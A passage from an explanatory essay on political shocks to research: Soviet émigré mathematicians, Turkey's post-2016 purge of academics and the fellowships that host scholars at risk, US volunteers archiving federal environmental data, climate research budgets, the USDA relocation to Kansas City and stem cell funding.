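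Americans in the Soviet fields also became less likely to write a very highly cited paper and more likely to move to a weaker university or stop publishing. Something else could also have hurt those fields, such as lower American spending on them after the Cold War. As evidence against this, Borjas and Doran find that the effects varied by country with how many émigrés arrived and how much local mathematicians depended on international journals.

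The newcomers brought new ideas as well as competition. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. A Soviet visitor helped him. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration*, found that research teams grew more in fields where Soviet work had been strong, perhaps because each researcher suddenly had more to learn. Still, the papers émigrés wrote in the United States only roughly made up for those that Americans no longer wrote.

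The 31% rise in chemical patents after 1933 doesn't contradict this, because it came from people new to the émigrés' fields, whom industry could hire. Young mathematicians depended mainly on university posts, and in 1991–92 citizens of Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of new posts. That year, 12% of new mathematics PhDs in America were unemployed. The émigrés' students did better than other students at the same universities, but students whose American advisers worked in the Soviet fields lost more than the émigrés' students gained.

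Emigration may still have been good for mathematics as a whole. Émigrés to the United States averaged 1.3 papers a year from 1978 to 1991 and 1.6 from 1992 to 2008, while the average for those who stayed in the former Soviet Union fell from about 0.6 to 0.45. Some of this gap arises because Borjas and Doran counted as émigrés only mathematicians who published mostly from abroad after 1992, which excludes anyone who emigrated and never published again.

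## From 2016: purged Turkish academics and the programs that host scholars at risk

On January 11, 2016, 1,128 academics and other intellectuals in Turkey published a petition titled "We will not be a party to this crime." They wanted the army to end its operations in the mostly Kurdish southeast and the government to negotiate a settlement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan accused them of spreading propaganda for a terrorist organization. A total of 2,212 academics in Turkey had signed by January 20, according to *'Academics for Peace'*, a report by the Turkish news site bianet. Prosecutors later put 822 of them on trial.

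### Dismissal by list

On July 15, 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces attempted a coup. The government blamed the followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, who denied any part in it, and declared a state of emergency that lasted two years. It dismissed more than 160,000 public servants, mostly for alleged links to Gülen's movement. Counts of the academics among them range from about 6,000 to more than 8,000. Only 406 of these academics had signed the peace petition, but their cases are the best documented.

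The government dismissed people by publishing emergency decrees with lists of names. A decree of April 2017 described everyone on its list as having "membership, affiliation, connection or contact" with terrorist or similar groups, and removed them without further procedure. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's panel of constitutional lawyers, objected that the decrees cited no verifiable evidence about any individual. Turkish academics on the lists therefore did not know what claims they had to disprove, whereas the German law of 1933 had at least let people try to prove that they qualified for an exemption.

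Dismissal also meant a lifetime ban on public employment, which ruled out every state university. Private employers could find out about the dismissal from a code in the social security records that identifies people removed by the decrees. In an online survey of 1,629 dismissed public servants, 65% had been unable to find a job registered with social security, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s post-coup purge created a decade of ‘civil death,’ rights group says*. The respondents volunteered through networks of dismissed people, so the true share could be quite different. Ankara University changed its admission rules to exclude anyone dismissed from public service, so Cenk Yiğiter, a former law professor there, could not enroll as an undergraduate.

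### Cancelled passports

The decrees also cancelled the passports of the people they dismissed. Unlike the German scholars of the 1930s, a Turkish scholar could have a paid position waiting abroad and still have no legal way to leave Turkey.

Ali Deniz Gür, a sociologist, won a doctoral place and a paid assistantship at Georgia State University in April 2018. Yasin Bedir, a lawyer, won a place and a scholarship at Nantes the same year. Neither could start, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Gür and Bedir v. Türkiye* (2025) records that Gür had no valid passport for about three years and Bedir for about eighteen months. Two research assistants from Istanbul, Alphan Telek and Edgar Şar, had places in Paris and Florence and lost their passports for two years and eight months. A change in the law in 2019 eventually let dismissed academics get passports again. The court awarded Telek and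 Şar €12,000 each in March 2023, more than five years after they applied, according to its press release, *Cancellation of passports of three academics following attempted coup in 2016* (2023).

Some academics escaped the ban. Zeynep Kıvılcım, a lecturer at Istanbul University, was visiting Germany when the government cancelled her passport, and she stayed and found academic work there. But scholars abroad could lose their legal status when their passports expired. The Human Rights Foundation of Turkey interviewed nine dismissed academics in Germany and France and found that some consulates had refused to issue new passports, which scholars needed to apply for residence permits. Times Higher Education's *Turkish refugee academics ‘facing rights violations abroad’* (2021) reports that some scholars had stopped lecturing because students complained about them to Turkish consulates.

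### Ten years of appeals

In January 2017 the government set up a commission to hear appeals against dismissal. By the time it finished in January 2023, it had accepted 17,960 of 127,292 applications, or 14%. It rejected 385 applications from petition signatories but did not announce those decisions until the end of 2021, and the signatories could not go to the administrative courts before then.

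In July 2019, the Constitutional Court ruled that convicting academics for signing the petition violated their freedom of expression. Within a year, 622 of the 822 trials had ended in acquittal. The acquittals did not restore anyone's job, because the government treats criminal guilt and fitness for public service as separate questions.

The signatories brought 384 suits to get their posts back. The lower courts decided 173 in their favor and 190 against, and the outcome of the rest is unclear. bianet's *Barış Akademisyenlerinin 215 dosyası Danıştay’da bekliyor* (2026) reports that by November 6, 2026, only 23 reinstatements had become final, fewer than 6% of the 406, and 215 cases were waiting at the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The ruling party says 15% of all dismissed public servants have been reinstated. Final reinstatements of signatories stood at 14 in April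 and 18 in July, so the pace has picked up a little. However, MLSA's *A decade after a declaration* (2026) reports that by July the Council of State had also overturned 29 rulings in favor of academics.

The results of appeals are hard to predict. Gül Köksal and Hakan Koçak signed the same petition and lost their posts at Kocaeli University on the same day. Köksal returned to work in April 2026 under an appeal court order, which the university has challenged. In October, bianet's *Barış Bildirisi’nde yargı çelişkisi* (2026) reported that an appeal court in Ankara had turned Koçak down, even though the Council of State had held in other cases that a signature alone was not proof of a link to terrorism. The Council has also ruled, at least once, that signing was enough and that lower courts need not follow the Constitutional Court.

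Getting a post back does not immediately restore someone's ability to do research. Savaş Karabulut, a seismologist, rejoined his old university in April 2026 and had no office for 73 days. He told a Turkish newspaper that he had to teach a doctoral course in a room without desks, chairs or a board (Stockholm Center for Freedom, *Turkish academic reinstated after dismissal reports workplace harassment, obstacles to teaching*, 2026).

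### What the purge did to research

In *The aftereffects of mass dismissals and detentions of academics at Turkish universities*, Hosoglu and Aktürk (2024) counted the papers published by all 108 state universities from 2012 to 2019. The decrees removed 3,452 of these universities' 60,385 professors of all ranks, or 5.7%. The researchers estimated what output would have been without the purge by extending the 2012–2016 trend in a straight line. Output fell from 52,168 papers in 2016 to 47,940 in 2017, and it was 12–14% below that trend in each year from 2017 to 2019. Because the shortfall was about twice the share of professors dismissed, they conclude that the purge also slowed down the people who stayed.

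The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which years are used to draw the trend line. Output grew unusually fast in 2015, so a line through 2014 and 2015 alone would put the 2018 shortfall at 27% instead of 13%. An advocacy group's earlier estimate of a 28% fall in research covered only 12 selected universities.

A comparison between universities is more informative. From 2016 to 2017, average output fell by 13.5% at universities that had lost at least a tenth of their professors, and by 6.0% at those that had lost less than a twentieth. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore

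−13.5 − (−6.0) = −7.5 percentage points.

By 2019 the gap had narrowed to about 5 points. But the two groups were already diverging in 2016, when the purge had only just begun, with output falling at the hardest-hit universities and rising at the others. The purge probably reduced output, but we can't tell from these figures by how much. Comparing the two groups also leaves out any harm that all universities shared, and the fall at the least-purged universities suggests there was some.

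In Germany, Waldinger found that professors who lost local colleagues published as much as before. Turkish professors may have reacted differently because they had reason to fear being on the next dismissal list. An earlier study by Aktürk found a notable decline among family-medicine academics who had kept their posts.

Turkish universities also replaced people much faster than German ones had. By 2019 they had 67,382 professors, more than before the purge, and published 0.85 papers per professor, compared with 0.86 in 2016. The replacements may not have been as good, however. Among Turkey's physiology professors, the 31 who lost their posts had generally published more than the 209 who kept them.

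The dismissed scholars' employment is better documented than their publications. About five years after the dismissals, 39% of the dismissed signatories still had no full-time job and 14% earned less than the minimum wage, according to Duvar English's *39% of Peace Academics still do not have full-time jobs, report shows*.

### The solidarity academies

Some dismissed scholars went on teaching outside the universities. At Kocaeli, the government dismissed all 19 signatories on September 1, 2016, and they founded the Kocaeli Solidarity Academy, which brought together students, members of civil society groups and other local people. Dismissed scholars in other cities formed similar groups. In January 2018 the Kocaeli academy won approval as a legal association, but this did not give it the powers of a university.

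It could hold classes and seminars, and its members could keep working together. Koçak told bianet that it had helped him while he was away from his students, and that it proved research did not have to happen in a university. But it could not award degrees, so nobody could earn a doctorate there and go on to an academic post. That is a serious limit if the greatest harm falls on people at the start of their careers, as it did in Germany after 1933. It also could not easily replace a laboratory. An economist or a sociologist can do a lot of work with a library and a few colleagues, but a seismologist needs instruments and data. The academies retained scholars in place without a salary, and they probably preserved working relationships better than research output.

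### How rescue works now

Several organizations divide the work of finding temporary posts for threatened scholars. Cara, the British council founded in 1933, runs a fellowship program and has recently concentrated on the Middle East and parts of Africa. It dropped the word "refugee" from its name in 2014 because many of the academics it supports hope to go home. Scholars at Risk, an international network, mainly matches scholars with universities willing to host them.

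The Scholar Rescue Fund, part of the Institute of International Education (IIE) in New York, provides money as well as a placement. It accepts threatened and displaced scholars from any country, takes applications all year and decides at least quarterly, or faster in an emergency. IIE's *For Scholars* lists an award of $30,000 for one year at a host institution, and most fellows can apply for a second and final year. The award was $25,000 until donors gave more. The fund's 2026 call for applications reports 1,195 fellows from 62 countries, at 532 host institutions. The fund has awarded more than 2,000 fellowships, so most fellows seem to have received the second year.

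Germany's program supports scholars for longer, with fellowships of two years and a possible third. The Humboldt Foundation and the German foreign ministry started it in 2016 and named it after Philipp Schwartz, the pathologist who arranged the Istanbul appointments of the 1930s. About 58% of its first 162 fellows came from Turkey. They must have left before they lost their passports or found another way out. A German institution applies on the scholar's behalf, names a mentor, and supplies proof of the danger, such as an assessment by Cara or Scholars at Risk. Unlike the foundation's other programs, it does not select mainly for scientific excellence, the criterion the Rockefeller Foundation had insisted on in 1940. In 2017 France started PAUSE, a national program that helps institutions pay to host scientists and artists in exile. After 2022, Russian scholars applied to the same programs.

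These totals count placements, not lasting careers, and in the 1930s many more scholars were placed than went on to lasting careers. The Humboldt Foundation's *Evaluation of the Philipp Schwartz Initiative* reports that the Viennese agency Technopolis assessed the German program in 2019 and found that it had largely achieved its goals. Those goals were to build support for threatened researchers at host institutions, improve the fellows' career prospects, raise awareness and encourage networking. The program could have achieved most of them even if few fellows ever found a permanent post. The assessment also came only three years after the program began, which was too early to tell how many would.

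### Whether short fellowships only postpone the end of a career

Critics of these programs argue that two years abroad only delays the end of a scholar's career if the scholar then has to leave research. The German fellows' experience partly supports this. Among those surveyed, 72% lacked advanced skills in the language of their new country and 75% had brought a family with at least one child. They had to arrange housing, schools and residence papers while competing with local researchers for the next job. Many also received a stipend rather than an employment contract, so they had to organize their own social security and felt less a part of the institution. Scholars at Risk surveyed more than 300 scholars and practitioners in 2025, and the resulting report, summarized by EURAXESS Bulgaria, recommended longer placements and more help with languages and careers.

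The programs have responded mainly by adding help during the fellowship, such as the mentoring and career training that the Scholar Rescue Fund now offers. They can also reply that their first task is to get people to safety, and that someone who is still doing research after two years at least has a chance of another post. This is a fair answer for scholars who lack contacts or don't understand the local job market, but it helps less when a scholar's field has no vacancies.

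Longer fellowships would leave fewer places unless donors gave more. At $30,000 a year, $1.2 million can support 20 scholars for two years or 8 scholars for five. If most people can go home or find work within two years, the shorter fellowship is better. Beveridge had expected something like that in 1933. In Turkey, the first signatories could not take their dismissals to court for five years, and Köksal waited nine and a half years to return. For scholars in that position, a two-year fellowship works only if it leads to a job abroad, so it would make sense to reserve some money for longer awards to those who are close to getting such a job.

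## From 2016: copying US federal environmental data

In 2016, the year of the Turkish purge, many American scientists began to fear losing their data rather than their jobs. Donald Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, won the presidential election that November. US agencies produced much of the data that climate scientists around the world relied on, and stored almost all of it on their own computers. Some scientists also remembered that Stephen Harper's government in Canada had recently suppressed environmental data.

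The first event for copying American data, "Guerrilla Archiving", took place at the University of Toronto in December 2016. Its organizers later formed the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of academics and volunteers. Librarians and environmental researchers at the University of Pennsylvania started DataRefuge, which held its first event in January 2017. *Preserving Under Pressure* (Rothfritz, 2026) counts over 50 events with nearly 1,500 participants. By May 2017 they had collected over 400 datasets from 33 agencies (Price, 2018, *Data Refuge Project Shares Statistics, Update in New Blog Post*).

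An older project, the End of Term Web Archive, copied far more. It has saved government websites at the end of every presidential term since 2008. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves web pages and makes them public through its Wayback Machine, runs the project with the Library of Congress and several university libraries. EDGI's *Archiving Data* reports that the Internet Archive saved over 200 terabytes between the fall of 2016 and the spring of 2017, about half from websites and half from the file servers where agencies store data.

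### From a list of pages to a copy scientists can trust

The government had no good inventory of its data, so the volunteers first had to find out what existed. Janz (2019), in *The Data Refuge Project for Protecting Federal Data in the United States*, explains that without one, the organizers couldn't tell what share of the data they had saved or what to save first. EDGI divided the work by agency. Volunteers went through the agencies' websites and used a browser extension to nominate 63,076 pages for copying.

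Which data seemed most at risk depended on the threat people feared. A hostile official would presumably start with well-known climate data. Janz, who helped to found DataRefuge, worried more about budget cuts, which could eliminate the jobs of the people who maintained the data and leave the computers to break down. Such cuts might endanger an obscure dataset with a single caretaker more than a famous one.

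For ordinary pages, the Internet Archive used a crawler, a program that saves a page and follows its links to others. Crawlers have trouble with pages that show data only after a visitor types a query or clicks on a map. Volunteers found datasets on 21,798 of the nominated pages, including 7,129 with interactive features and 3,576 with a database. Someone usually had to write a separate program to extract these. For a database of river measurements, the program might request the data for each station and year in turn and save the results.

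The volunteers then had to show that their copies were genuine, because once an agency deletes the original, nobody can compare the copy with it. DataRefuge kept a chain of custody, a record of how each copy had passed from the agency's website to the archive. Other volunteers used checksums, short strings of characters that a program calculates from a file and that change if even one digit in the file changes. In *Wanted*, a volunteer posting as DaKnOb (2016) described calculating a checksum for each dataset and signing the whole list with cryptographic keys.

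Anyone can recalculate a file's checksum to tell whether the file has changed since the volunteer signed the list. But the checksum can't show that the volunteer downloaded the right file, or all of it. It would help if two people separately downloaded the file while the original was still online and got the same result.

Finally, somebody had to store the copies and help people find them. DataRefuge set up a public catalog, but the Data Rescue Project later wrote in a guide that storing the data and making it easy to find had been the main difficulty of the 2017 effort. Agencies also kept updating their data, so the copies soon went out of date. By the summer of 2017, Janz and her colleagues had concluded that volunteers could not sustain the effort. They wanted libraries to hold backup copies of federal data, as many already did for printed government publications. Battista (2017), a librarian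 at New York University, doubted that libraries could solve the whole problem alone.

### What disappeared between 2017 and 2021

Agencies deleted very little data. After Trump's first year, Rinberg, Anjur-Dietrich and colleagues reported for EDGI that they had no evidence of an agency removing any climate dataset (*Changing the Digital Climate*, 2018). Covering the whole term, Nost, Gehrke and colleagues wrote that watchdog groups had mostly not seen data destroyed outright (*Visualizing changes to US federal environmental agency websites, 2016–2020*, 2021). The number of datasets listed on data.gov, the government's catalog, did fall from 195,245 in February 2017 to about 156,000 in late April. By mid-May it was back to 192,648, according to Water Education Colorado's *Data Rescue*.

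Web pages changed much more. On April 28, 2017, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took down its main climate change website, including a 380-page site for state, local and tribal governments. About three months later, the agency put up a replacement that left out more than 200 pages of climate information. It also published a snapshot of its old website, but the snapshot lacked a student's guide to climate change, probably because of a copying error. The guide survived in the Wayback Machine.

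Other pages became harder to find. Nost and colleagues compared 2016 and 2020 Wayback Machine copies of 2,478 EPA pages. About 24% of the links between these pages had disappeared, and by 2020, 20% of the pages had no links from others in the sample. In a larger sample of federal environmental pages, the term "climate change" appeared 38% less often. EDGI chose these pages because it expected them to be important under Trump, so the figures probably overstate how much federal websites changed overall.

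The timing of the removals also mattered. EDGI's *New Report Shows Pattern Under Trump of Federal Agencies Removing Public Information* (2021) covers more than 1,000 changes over four years. Half of the changes related to regulations were removals of information, and over 80% of those removals came just before or during a formal proceeding on the regulation. An archived copy is little help to someone who wants to comment on a proposed rule but doesn't know the archive exists.

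Some of the changes had innocent explanations, and some did not come from the administration. The National Park Service took down climate plans for 92 parks in 2017 and restored them after making them comply with accessibility rules. The Energy Department said its career staff had dropped the word "clean" from the name of the Clean Energy Investment Center. The Federal Highway Administration replaced "climate change" with "resilience" in a program's name before Trump took office. EDGI's *Work in Progress* describes how the Biden administration later restored some of the missing material.

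### Whether the alarm was excessive

Some people thought in 2016 that the volunteers were overreacting, and the next four years partly proved them right. Federal data centers already had backups. In early 2025, Rothfritz interviewed 16 people from the movement. One described the events as "collective therapy", and many had come to see the emphasis on downloading as short-sighted, because data are hard to use without documentation.

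Defenders of the movement can reply that agencies deleted so little because people were watching. Nost and colleagues cite an EPA employee who told a reporter that "no one is willing to touch the website" for fear of news stories. But this is one anecdote about monitoring web pages, not copying data, and the EPA removed a great many pages despite the monitoring. Copying might deter deletion by making it pointless, but it might also give an official an excuse to delete the original. There is no known case of an official who wanted to delete a dataset but held back because a copy existed.

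The law did little to deter removals either, because taking down a web page does not count as destroying a public record under the Federal Records Act. British law, by contrast, requires regular copying of government websites. A better defense of the volunteers is that copying took few resources and nobody could know in December 2016 what the new government would do. Eight years later, agencies did start removing datasets.

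### Removals and rebuilding in 2025 and 2026

In the first 100 days after Trump returned to office in January 2025, EDGI counted 632 important changes to federal environmental websites, 70% more than the 371 it counted in the same period of 2017. It was monitoring only 4,429 pages this time, down from more than 25,000 (Michigan Public, *Far more environmental data is being deleted in Trump's second term*, 2025). The real increase was therefore probably larger, but it is hard to say by how much, since EDGI presumably kept watching the pages most likely to change. *Climate of Suppression* (Pacenza, Gehrke and colleagues, 2025) found that information about environmental racism had disappeared from federal websites entirely.

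This time agencies removed data as well as text, often on subjects other than the environment. Lynda Kellam of the Data Rescue Project, a coalition formed that winter, told the Columbia Journalism Review that agencies were taking data out of studies that did not match the administration's ideology. A doctors' group sued over missing health information, arguing that its members needed it to treat patients. In February 2025 a federal judge ordered the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies to restore web pages, but the order concerned health information and did not restore the environmental pages.

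Outside groups rebuilt several environmental tools from copies. In January 2025 the administration took down the Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool, a map of the places that suffer most from pollution and climate change. EDGI put a working copy online soon afterwards. According to EDGI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Public Environmental Data Partners, a coalition EDGI launched in November 2024, archived more than 300 datasets in 2025 and restored access to five federal tools. These included the EPA's EJScreen and the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Future Risk Index.

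The largest rebuilding project needed experienced people as much as copies of the data. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration laid off the staff of Climate.gov, its popular site for explaining climate data, and closed the site in June 2025. Three former employees started to re-create it that August, and the new site, Climate.us, opened in June 2026. NPR's *Ex-NOAA employees re-create a valuable climate data site shut down by Trump* (2026) reports that they raised about $280,000 from the public and recruited about 80 scientists as volunteers. A grant from an anonymous donor will keep the site going until at least February 2027. Most of the data were still on government servers, where few people could find them. The team downloaded them fairly easily but had more difficulty with technical problems, such as building a new search function. Because the team had run the original site,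 it already knew how to choose and explain the data.

The removals have continued. On September 10, 2026, the EPA took down its website on climate change research. The Wayback Machine had saved the homepage two days earlier, and several resources it linked to are still online, according to EDGI's *EPA’s Website on Climate Change Research Goes Dark* (2026).

EDGI says it could respond quickly in 2025 because it had prepared, and how quickly it replaced the screening tool supports this. Other groups had prepared too. Harvard's Library Innovation Lab released more than 300,000 datasets that it had collected during 2024 and 2025. According to the Internet Archive's *Update on the 2024/2025 End of Term Web Archive* (2025), the End of Term project had saved more than 500 terabytes by February 2025, with a third of its work still to do. The National Archives' *Announcing the 2024 End of Term Web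 Archive Initiative* (2024) puts all the project's earlier collections together at a little over 500 terabytes.

The copies from 2017 were probably less useful than the experience of making them, since any data that agencies had updated since then was eight years out of date. The Data Rescue Project's guide recommends the 2017 workflow, even though many of the workflow's software tools no longer work. The project's *A Year in Data Rescue* reports that over 900 volunteers saved more than 2,500 datasets in its first year, about six times as many as DataRefuge had collected. But EDGI began Trump's second term with fewer volunteers than it had in 2017, a common problem for safeguards that haven't been needed for several years.

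### Measurements that stop

In June 2026 the White House backed away from a plan to remove half a dozen buoys from the Pacific Ocean. The buoys measure sea surface temperature, currents, and chemical changes caused by carbon dioxide and other pollutants. Volunteers could copy everything the buoys have recorded so far. But if the government had removed the buoys, the record would have ended that day, and nobody could have taken the missing measurements later.

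New buoys would not fully repair the record. Suppose the government removed the old ones in 2026 and installed replacements in 2030, and the old thermometers had read 0.1 degrees too high. The record would show 0.1 degrees less warming than really happened. Scientists can correct for this by running the old and new instruments side by side for a while, but only if the old ones are still working.

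Keeping buoys at sea takes ships, spare parts and technicians every year, so if the government stops paying, someone else has to fund the work. Janz acknowledged that DataRefuge could save the results of past research but could not prevent gaps in data collection. Such gaps are also harder to notice than a missing web page. EDGI's Gretchen Gehrke told NPR that she was worried about agencies quietly ending climate data collection, and that outsiders don't even know what the government still collects.

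## 2017–2021: who did US climate work when the federal government pulled back

The Trump administration asked for deep cuts to climate research in each of its four budget requests from 2017 to 2020, and Congress rejected most of them. A president's budget request has no legal force. Congress writes the spending bills, which set the yearly funding that buoys and satellites need.

### What the White House requested and what Congress enacted

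Climate Central (2017) reported that the administration's first budget request would have cut the climate research program at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) by 19%. Congress kept it at $158 million. Eos, a magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reports that Congress also funded four of the five NASA Earth science missions that the administration wanted to end. NASA had already canceled the fifth, an instrument for measuring the energy that the Earth reflects and gives off.

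The table shows other examples, in millions of dollars. The figures come from budget summaries by AGU (2018, 2020), UCAR (*Administration proposes FY20 cuts to federal science programs*) and the House Budget Committee Democrats, and from news reports by Gizmodo and Roll Call (2020). Some figures are rounded.

| Program and fiscal year | Year before | Requested | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA climate research, 2018 | 158 | 128 | 158 |
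| NASA Earth science, 2018 | 1,921 | 1,754 | 1,920 |
| Environmental Protection Agency, 2018 | 8,100 | 6,000 | 8,100 |
| NASA Earth science, 2019 | 1,920 | 1,784 | 1,931 |
| Energy Department, efficiency and renewables, 2020 | 2,379 | 343 | 2,850 |
| NOAA research office, 2020 | 570 | 335 | 590 |
| NOAA as a whole, 2021 | 5,352 | 4,634 | 5,400 |

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress in 2017 and 2018, so the president's own party rejected the first cuts he proposed. The next year it came close to accepting one. The White House asked for a 38% cut to NOAA's climate research for 2019, and the House of Representatives put the full cut in its bill, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The program still received $159 million. By 2021 it had $182 million, 15% more than in 2018, according to AGU (2020).

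### What the money did not protect

Congress controlled the budgets, but the administration still decided whom to ask for advice. It closed or dismissed several scientific panels, and in June 2019 Trump ordered agencies to abolish at least a third of the advisory committees that were not required by law.

Scientists also became careful about their wording. NPR found that the number of National Science Foundation grants with "climate change" in the title or summary fell sharply in 2017. Applicants could drop the phrase without changing the project, so the count does not measure how much research was lost. Anyone who later searches the public record for climate grants will miss some.

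### Who stepped in

A 1990 law requires the government to publish a National Climate Assessment, a report on how climate change affects the country. A 15-member committee advised on how local officials and businesses could use the assessment, until the administration let the committee's charter expire in August 2017. New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, invited the members to continue. They regrouped with support from the state, Columbia University and the American Meteorological Society, and published their recommendations in April 2019. The government still produced the assessment, in November 2018, so the independent committee only had to replace the advice on how to use it.

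In October 2018, the EPA dismissed a panel of about 20 experts who had been helping it review the limits on fine particles, a kind of air pollution that comes largely from burning fuel. A year later, the experts held their own public meeting, hosted by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. They concluded that the annual limit of 12 micrograms per cubic meter of air was too high and recommended 8 to 10. The EPA kept it at 12 in December 2020, then lowered it to 9 in 2024, under President Biden. By then the panel's chair, Christopher Frey, had worked at the agency. Independent advice of this kind costs little more than travel and a meeting room, but the agency was free to ignore it.

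The governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance in June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. About two dozen states eventually joined and promised to cut their emissions in line with the American pledge. Their efforts replaced some federal climate policy but very little federal research.

In 2018, Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor of New York, gave $4.5 million to the UN climate secretariat to make up for a cut in the US contribution. One donor could do this because the secretariat, which organizes the international negotiations, had a modest budget.

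In September 2018 Governor Jerry Brown announced a more ambitious plan, in which California would work with the company Planet Labs to find sources of methane and other pollutants by satellite. The plan led to Carbon Mapper, a project whose first satellite reached orbit in August 2024, more than five years after Brown left office. Private donors paid for much of the project, but the satellite still depended on the federal expertise it was partly meant to replace, because NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory built the main instrument.

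NASA's Earth satellites, NOAA's long-term measurements of the ocean and atmosphere, and the federal grants that pay most university climate scientists survived mainly because Congress kept funding them. No state or foundation came close to taking them over. NASA's Earth science alone cost more than 400 times as much per year as Bloomberg's payment.

### Moving two agencies to Kansas City

Relocation can also weaken a government's own research, whether or not the government intends it to. In June 2019 the Agriculture Department announced that it would move most jobs at two research agencies from Washington to Kansas City. The Economic Research Service studies farming, food and the rural economy, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture funds agricultural research. Their staff had about four months to decide whether to move or leave their jobs.

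The department said the move would help it recruit, bring the agencies closer to farmers and save more than $300 million over 15 years. *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that this estimate left out the cost of losing staff and disrupting their work. Mick Mulvaney, the president's chief of staff, joked that the move was "a wonderful way to streamline government," according to KSTP's *USDA relocations curtail ag research, farmer confidence*. The joke suggests that the White House did not mind the staff departures, but it doesn't prove that the White House planned them.

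GAO's *Agency Relocations* (2022) reports that by July 2020 each agency had about 150 permanent staff, down from 273 at the research service and 288 at the institute in September 2018. The research service published half as many journal articles and research reports in fiscal year 2020 as in fiscal year 2018 (Government Executive, 2023). But it kept up its regular outlook reports, because the law required them and managers gave them priority.

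The institute lost seven of its eight budget staff in one year. It pays yearly grants that help state universities maintain their capacity for agricultural research. In earlier years it had made a first payment on at least a third of these grants by the end of March, but in 2020 it had made none by then, and the payments came about two months late.

By June 2022 the research service had 285 permanent staff and the institute had 323. Their output and speed had largely recovered by the previous fall. But by then 66% of staff at the research service and 79% at the institute had been there for two years or less, compared with less than a fifth at each before the move. The share of Black employees at the institute had fallen from 47% to 19%. Institute officials said remote work seemed to have attracted more applicants. The institute hired 71 people into permanently remote jobs between August 2021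 and May 2022, so part of the recovery came from no longer requiring all staff to work in Kansas City.

The two agencies recovered much faster than the German departments purged after 1933, probably because they could hire from a large pool of trained Americans and the people they had lost were not mainly their best. But GAO counted reports and processing days, which are weak measures of quality. KSTP described the work after the move as less frequent and smaller in scope, and some farmers had started looking elsewhere for data.

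The country probably lost less than the agencies did. Many of the researchers who refused to move had families in Washington and found other jobs, according to WNYC's *USDA Research Agencies 'Decimated' By Forced Move*.

### Replacing federal money for stem cell research

The best-measured case of other funders stepping in is human embryonic stem cell research. These cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, but obtaining them destroys an embryo. In August 2001, President George W. Bush therefore limited federal funding to cell lines (self-renewing cultures) that already existed. Scientists could still use private or state money to study new lines.

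*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) counted how many later papers by American and foreign scientists cited 16 important early papers on stem cells and 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes. American laboratories had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, but the new policy applied only to stem cells.

Their method is a difference-in-differences with an extra comparison between countries. In simplified form,

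shortfall = 1 − (S after / S before) ÷ (R after / R before)

Here S is the number of American follow-up papers on stem cells divided by the number of foreign ones, and R is the same ratio for RNA interference. If S fell from 1 to 0.4, while R fell from 1 to 0.8 because research was growing faster abroad, the shortfall would be 1 − 0.4/0.8, or 50%. Using S alone, it would look like 60%.

Furman and colleagues estimate that the real shortfall was 59% in 2002–2003 and 29% in 2004–2007. By 2007 American output was no longer clearly below the expected level. The August policy can hardly explain the 51% shortfall in 2001, because a project takes at least six months to produce a paper. Uncertainty is a more likely cause, since the new administration had stopped considering grant applications in this field while it reviewed the rules.

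The top 25 American universities almost caught up after 2003, while other institutions recovered only partly. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind in 2001 but not afterwards. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006. Its scientists had to keep this research physically separate from anything the federal government funded, so several ran two laboratories.

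*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found that Americans contributed to 34% of the world's papers on these cells from 1999 to 2010, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference. It concluded, more optimistically than Furman and colleagues, that the policy had no significant overall effect. But only 42 of the 1,847 papers appeared in the first five years, so a severe early loss would barely change the total. Both studies conclude that American research recovered, but the study by Furman and colleagues better shows how much was lost first.

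They differ more on what drove the recovery. Vakili and colleagues emphasize state governments, which provided $250 million in 2007, and show that output grew fastest in the states that paid early. But no state funded research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, after the recovery had begun. Private donors and foreign partners probably started the recovery, and state money then helped sustain it.

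The small size of the stem cell field also helped. The federal government spent about $24 million on human embryonic stem cell research in 2005, and Furman and colleagues think private funding was roughly as large. NASA's Earth science budget was about 80 times the federal amount. Even with wealthy universities and an exciting new field, replacing federal support took about three years, and NASA could not leave a satellite unattended for that long.

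### The larger cuts of 2025 and 2026

In his second term, Trump cut staff without waiting for Congress to cut budgets. GAO's *Department of Agriculture*, published in November 2026, reports that the department's workforce fell by 20% between December 2024 and March 2026, from about 91,000 to 73,000. The National Institute of Food and Agriculture, which had rebuilt its staff after the move to Kansas City, lost 41% of its workforce.

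The department now wants to carry out a much larger relocation, moving more than half of its 4,600 Washington-area employees to regional offices (Douglas 2026, *US farm agency staff warn trade, research, aid programs at risk*). In a union survey of its foreign trade staff, only 3.8% said they would go to Kansas City, and more than 71% said they would leave the agency if their jobs moved. Unions are suing to stop the plan, so they have a reason to publicize such results, but the losses after 2019 make the results believable. Scientists at the department's research center in Beltsville, Maryland, have also received notices, and employees there warned that moving could interrupt tomato and strawberry breeding.

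In 2022 USDA generally agreed with GAO's recommendations on planning for staff losses. Yet as of August 2026 it had not studied how many people would leave because of the new relocations, according to *USDA hasn’t looked at staff attrition ahead of relocations* (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026). It did not answer GAO's requests for any analysis behind the plan.

The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut NASA's science budget by almost half and closed NOAA's research office. Congress again protected much of the money, rejecting most of these proposals in January 2026. But an agency that has lost experienced staff cannot immediately do the same work when its budget is restored.

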